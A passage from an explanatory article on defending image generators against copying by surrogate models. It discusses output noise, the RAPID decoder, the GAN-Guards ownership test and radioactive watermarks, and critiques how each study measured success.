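Noise raises FID by itself, so a surrogate's FID can worsen even if it learned just as much. Even a surrogate that perfectly reproduced the service's noisy pictures would score worse against clean photos. Measuring the FID of the noisy pictures themselves would show how much of the increase comes from the noise. If the noise raised the victim's FID from 3.40 to 15 and the surrogate scored 17, the copying would have worked well, and customers would have received pictures almost as degraded as the surrogate's. Semantic interpolation can also make the service less useful to customers, since someone who wants 12 random faces may get one face at 12 ages.

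Noise aimed at a particular network can do more harm than random noise, but it may not affect a different network. Szyller and colleagues calculated such noise with the victim's discriminator and added it to the styled pictures, changing pixel values by up to 0.25, which is 64 brightness steps if the values run from 0 to 1, or 32 if they run from −1 to 1. The noise didn't fool the surrogate's discriminator, and the surrogate trained normally. Noise calculated with a CycleGAN generator also didn't disturb a Pix2Pix generator. An owner doesn't know which design a copier will choose, and Szyller and colleagues consider it too expensive to train several GANs just to prepare the noise.

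### A decoder that protects every picture

RAPID, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026, relies on the fact that most text-to-image models run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. When someone trains a surrogate of this kind, its own encoder first compresses the service's pictures, and the surrogate learns from the compressed versions.

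RAPID retrains the service's decoder so that its pictures look almost unchanged to people but a surrogate's encoder compresses them into something quite different. The training minimizes

$$L = \lambda_v L_{\text{vis}} - \lambda_z\,\text{MSE}(h_p, h_r) - \lambda_c\,\Delta E(\hat x_p, x_r)$$

Here $x_r$ is the original decoder's picture, and $h_r$ and $h_p$ are the compressed versions of the original and protected pictures, which the owner calculates with a stand-in for the attacker's encoder. The stand-in's decoder rebuilds the picture $\hat x_p$ from $h_p$, and $\Delta E$ measures how different two pictures' colors look to people. The minus signs reward large differences. $L_{\text{vis}}$ penalizes visible changes to the returned picture once they exceed set limits. Its weight $\lambda_v$ is 1,000, while the other two weights add up to 1, so keeping the picture's appearance takes priority.

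The color term helps because a large difference between compressed versions can leave the rebuilt picture's colors almost unchanged. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only that difference, it reached 115, but the colors changed by only 2.8. Adding the color term lowered the difference to 104 and raised the color change to 7.2.

RAPID adds no time per query because the protection is part of the decoder. In Wang and colleagues' tests, methods that calculate new noise for each picture took between 4.5 seconds and two minutes per picture and used about 33 GB of graphics-card memory.

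However, the same decoder changes have to work for every picture. Some earlier methods push each picture toward a chosen target, such as a Van Gogh version. Suppose the decoder can only shift all compressed pictures by the same number $\theta$, and reaching the targets for two pictures would take shifts of 1 and −1. The shift that minimizes $(\theta-1)^2+(\theta+1)^2$ is 0, which protects neither picture. RAPID instead makes $\theta^2$ as large as the visual limits allow, so it can shift both pictures in the same direction.

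### How much RAPID damaged the surrogates

Wang and colleagues used four open models as stand-ins for a commercial service. For each test, the attacker collected pictures for 500 prompts and used them to fine-tune SSD, an open text-to-image model. The researchers compared RAPID with five earlier methods, which they adapted to work through the decoder. Those methods were originally used to protect individual pictures, and the researchers note that the comparison doesn't test them in that use.

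The next table gives results with the model PixArt as the service. The scores come from QAlign, a vision-language model that rates picture quality from 1 to 5. The last column shows the most damaging of the five earlier methods in each row.

| Prompts | SSD before training | After unprotected pictures | After RAPID's pictures | After best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 4.63 | 3.10 | 1.59 | 2.30 |
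| Pokémon | 4.62 | 3.68 | 1.45 | 2.22 |
| Celebrity faces | 4.91 | 4.18 | 1.91 | 3.13 |
| Landscapes | 4.51 | 4.32 | 1.74 | 3.13 |

The surrogates trained on RAPID's pictures produced stripes and wrong colors. The protection also worked on subjects the decoder hadn't been trained to protect, which matters because customers can ask for any subject. A decoder trained only on animal faces lowered the surrogate's score to 2.02 for Pokémon, 1.78 for landscapes and 1.75 for celebrity faces.

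The protected pictures differed from the unprotected ones by 33.4 to 36.4 dB, a typical change of 4 to 5 brightness steps. The evidence that customers wouldn't mind the change consists of scores like this and sample pictures, not ratings by people.

As with Szyller and colleagues' noise, the protection depends on the surrogate's design. Training against one encoder gave limited protection against very different ones, so Wang and colleagues also trained a decoder against several encoders at once. Sample pictures from surrogates in two model families then showed clear damage. Many open models use the same few encoders or closely related ones, which makes this approach more practical than preparing for every possible GAN.

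### Does a worse score mean the ability was protected?

Training on unprotected pictures also lowered SSD's quality score in every row of the table. If QAlign measured what the surrogate had learned from the service, the lower scores would mean that copying an undefended service made the surrogate worse.

The problem is clearer in the tests where SSD was also the service's model. The surrogate started as the same model as its victim, so it had nothing to copy. Training on the victim's unprotected animal faces still lowered the surrogate's score from 4.63 to 3.02, so the drop reflected damage from the fine-tuning itself.

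Wang and colleagues also report FID and two scores that predict people's preferences and aesthetic judgments. None of these compares the surrogate's picture with the service's picture for the same prompt. The results don't include an FID for SSD before training, so they can't show whether training on unprotected pictures brought it closer to the service.

Which defense works better can also depend on the score used. With SSD as the service and animal prompts, the earlier method AdvDM raised the surrogate's FID to 86.72, while RAPID raised it only to 48.67. But RAPID did better on QAlign, where the surrogate scored 1.84 with RAPID and 2.71 with AdvDM. In another test, with a different fine-tuning method, the surrogate's FID was slightly better with RAPID (53.12) than without it (57.10), but its QAlign score fell from 3.32 to 2.59.

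To show that a defense keeps an ability from being copied, a tester needs to use an ability that the service has and the open model lacks. Suppose the service spells words in pictures correctly 80% of the time and the open model 20%. If training the open model on unprotected pictures produces a surrogate that scores 70%, while training it on protected pictures produces one that still scores 20%, the defense has protected the ability. If the second surrogate instead scores 65% but its pictures have stripes, it has learned to spell, and the defense has only made its pictures look worse.

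Stripes could still make a copy impossible to sell, so the damage is a deterrent even if the copy learns some of the original's ability. But the tests used 500 pictures per surrogate, while the published collections of GPT-4o's pictures contain tens of thousands to more than a million. RAPID's effect on training at that scale is unknown.

### Telling a copy from an honest lookalike

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove it. Agreement scores alone can't do that, because two companies that train good generators on similar photos will get similar pictures. Suppose two independent face generators each have an FID of 3.40 from the same real photos. By the triangle inequality, their FID from each other could be anywhere between 0 and 13.6. The eight GAN copies that Hu and Pang made in their main experiments had agreement scores between 1.02 and 8.76, within that range.

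Hu and Pang published an ownership test called GAN-Guards in 2025. It assumes that copies share traits with the victim that independently trained models lack. The researchers don't specify these traits but have a classifier learn them from examples:

1. The owner copies their own generator by training a surrogate on 50,000 of its pictures.
2. The owner trains an independent generator of the same design on different photos of the same kind.
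3. A classifier learns to separate 200,000 pictures from the victim and its copy from 200,000 pictures by the independent generator.
4. The classifier sorts 1,000 pictures from a suspect model. If it assigns at least 90% of them to the victim's side, the owner concludes that the suspect is a copy.

The owner doesn't have to change the victim, so the test works for generators already in use and doesn't lower their quality. Hu and Pang compared it with two earlier methods. One trains the generator to return a marked picture in response to a secret latent code. The other hides a string of bits, called a fingerprint, in the training photos so that the generator's pictures contain it too.

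| Suspect model | GAN-Guards | Secret code | Hidden fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen file of the victim | caught | caught | caught |
| Surrogate trained on the victim's pictures | caught | missed | missed |
| Independent model, different photos | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Independent model, same photos, new random seed | cleared | accused | accused |

The false accusations in the last row may be weak evidence about real disputes. The independent model seems to have gone through the same marking procedure as the victim, so it had the same mark. An ordinary GAN that a rival trained on unmarked photos wouldn't have it.

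GAN-Guards also detected surrogates that used other GAN designs, and its confidence stayed at almost 100% through four generations of copies of copies. It detected lower-quality copies too. Hu and Pang saved eight versions of one surrogate as its FID from the victim improved from 22 to 2, and the classifier assigned more than 98% of each version's pictures to the victim's side.

The reported accuracy is 100%, but the main comparison includes only two honest models. Although the test cleared both, its false-accusation rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Using 1,000 pictures from each suspect makes the verdict on that suspect more stable, but it doesn't show how the test would treat other honest models. Hu and Pang added a few more cases by repeating the test on other photo collections. The honest suspects also had the same design as the victim, whereas a real rival might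 well use a different one. The test should clear dozens of independent models with varied designs and training data before anyone relies on it in a dispute.

### Watermarks that failed to carry over

A watermark is a signal that the owner adds on purpose. To reveal a surrogate model, the watermark has to survive that model's training and appear in the pictures it generates.

Szyller and colleagues tried two kinds of watermark on their image translators. For a trigger-based watermark, they visibly altered 0.5% of the returned pictures by blurring them, removing the color or adding text. The owner records the inputs for those pictures and later checks whether a suspect model's outputs for them are altered in the same way. Traces of the watermark appeared early in the surrogate's training, then vanished as it learned its main task. In the Monet attack, 0.5% would be about 70 of the 14,034 pictures.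 A surrogate can fail to reproduce so few alterations and still have a low training loss.

They also tried to hide an invisible fingerprint in every returned picture. Either the network meant to add it produced random pixels, or the detector read the bits with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The fingerprint failed before the copying began, so this result doesn't show that a surrogate would lose a properly embedded fingerprint.

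### Watermarks built to survive copying

Before Szyller and colleagues' study, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had designed a watermark for this attack in *Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks* (2020). Their victim models remove rain from photos or ribs from chest X-rays. One network hides the same small image, such as a logo, in every output, and a second, the extractor, recovers it. The surrogate trains on $b+\delta$, where $b$ is the victim's normal output and $\delta$ is the hidden signal, so it can't reach the lowest loss without learning to add the signal too.

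The hidden image typically changed the rain-free photos by 2.6 brightness steps and the X-rays by 1. The extractor at first failed on most surrogates, whose outputs are less clean than the victim's, so Zhang and colleagues retrained it on the outputs of a surrogate they had trained themselves. The table shows how often the retrained extractor recovered the hidden image from surrogates with different network designs, all trained on squared pixel error.

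| Surrogate's design | X-rays, before retraining | X-rays, after | Rain removal, before | Rain removal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 0% | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| Residual network, 9 blocks | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Residual network, 16 blocks | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| U-Net | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The retraining used only a U-Net surrogate, so the other three rows show that the extractor works on designs it wasn't trained on. The extractor succeeded at least 86% of the time with U-Net surrogates trained on other losses.

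The retraining changed only the extractor, so the surrogates in the 0% columns must have learned something that the first extractor couldn't detect. A failed detection therefore doesn't prove that the surrogate lost the watermark.

The test could also wrongly identify an independent network as a copy. The extractor was retrained to return the logo for marked pictures, including the surrogate's slightly imperfect ones, and a blank image for clean photos, so it may partly have learned to recognize imperfections common to all such networks. Zhang and colleagues checked it on unmarked photos, but an accused rival would want it tested on the outputs of an independent rain-removal network that had never been trained on marked pictures.

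*Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking* (2021) reports that an improved version also survived when the copies used several different network designs. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) applied a different method to a CycleGAN. A surrogate with the same design reproduced nearly 80% of the watermark's bits, where guessing would get 50% on average. Whether 80% is convincing depends on the watermark's length. Random guessing would match at least 16 of 20 bits about once in 170 tries, but at least 80 of 100 bits less than once in a billion tries.

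Determined attackers can weaken the protection that spoiled outputs, ownership tests and watermarks provide. *Exploring Structure Consistency for Deep Model Watermarking* (2021) showed this for Zhang and colleagues' watermark.

### Watermarks in newer image generators

Researchers call a watermark radioactive if it is still detectable in the pictures of a second model trained on the first model's output. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) adds the realistic condition that the person checking the second model no longer has the pictures it trained on.

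Whether a watermark carries over to a model trained on marked pictures depends on the type of model. *BitMark* (2025) watermarks autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, by favoring certain patterns in the bits that encode it. After the researchers fine-tuned a second model of the same design on marked pictures, the detector found the watermark 99.7% of the time, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Evidence at the time suggested that watermarks for diffusion models didn't carry over.

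*HMARK* (2025) proposes a watermark for diffusion models that slightly changes what a picture shows, because these models are likely to learn changes in content. The watermark can also encode a message, so an owner could give each customer a different message and trace which account had supplied the training pictures.

*SERUM* (2026) reports measured success for diffusion models. The researchers watermarked pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained other models on them. The table shows how often the detector found the watermark in those models' pictures, again at a 1% false alarm rate.

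| Second model | Training | Watermark detected |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | small add-on (LoRA) | 52.30% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | all weights | 77.12% |
| SANA | all weights | 96.76% |

Even the 52% detection rate is useful when the owner can check several pictures. The detector would flag about 10 of 20 pictures from that model. If false alarms occurred independently, it would flag five or more of 20 from an unrelated model about once in 730,000 tries. But pictures from one model often share quirks, so a model that triggers one false alarm may trigger many. As with GAN-Guards, testing many unrelated models would give a more reliable estimate than testing many pictures from a few.

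If an owner's watermark shows up in another model's pictures, that is evidence that the model trained on the owner's pictures, or on pictures from a third model that had. It doesn't show that the model's developer queried the service, since the pictures could have come from a public data set. It also doesn't measure how much the model learned. The detector in *SERUM* flagged nearly 97% of SANA's pictures, but that doesn't show whether SANA had become any better at what Stable Diffusion 2.1 does.
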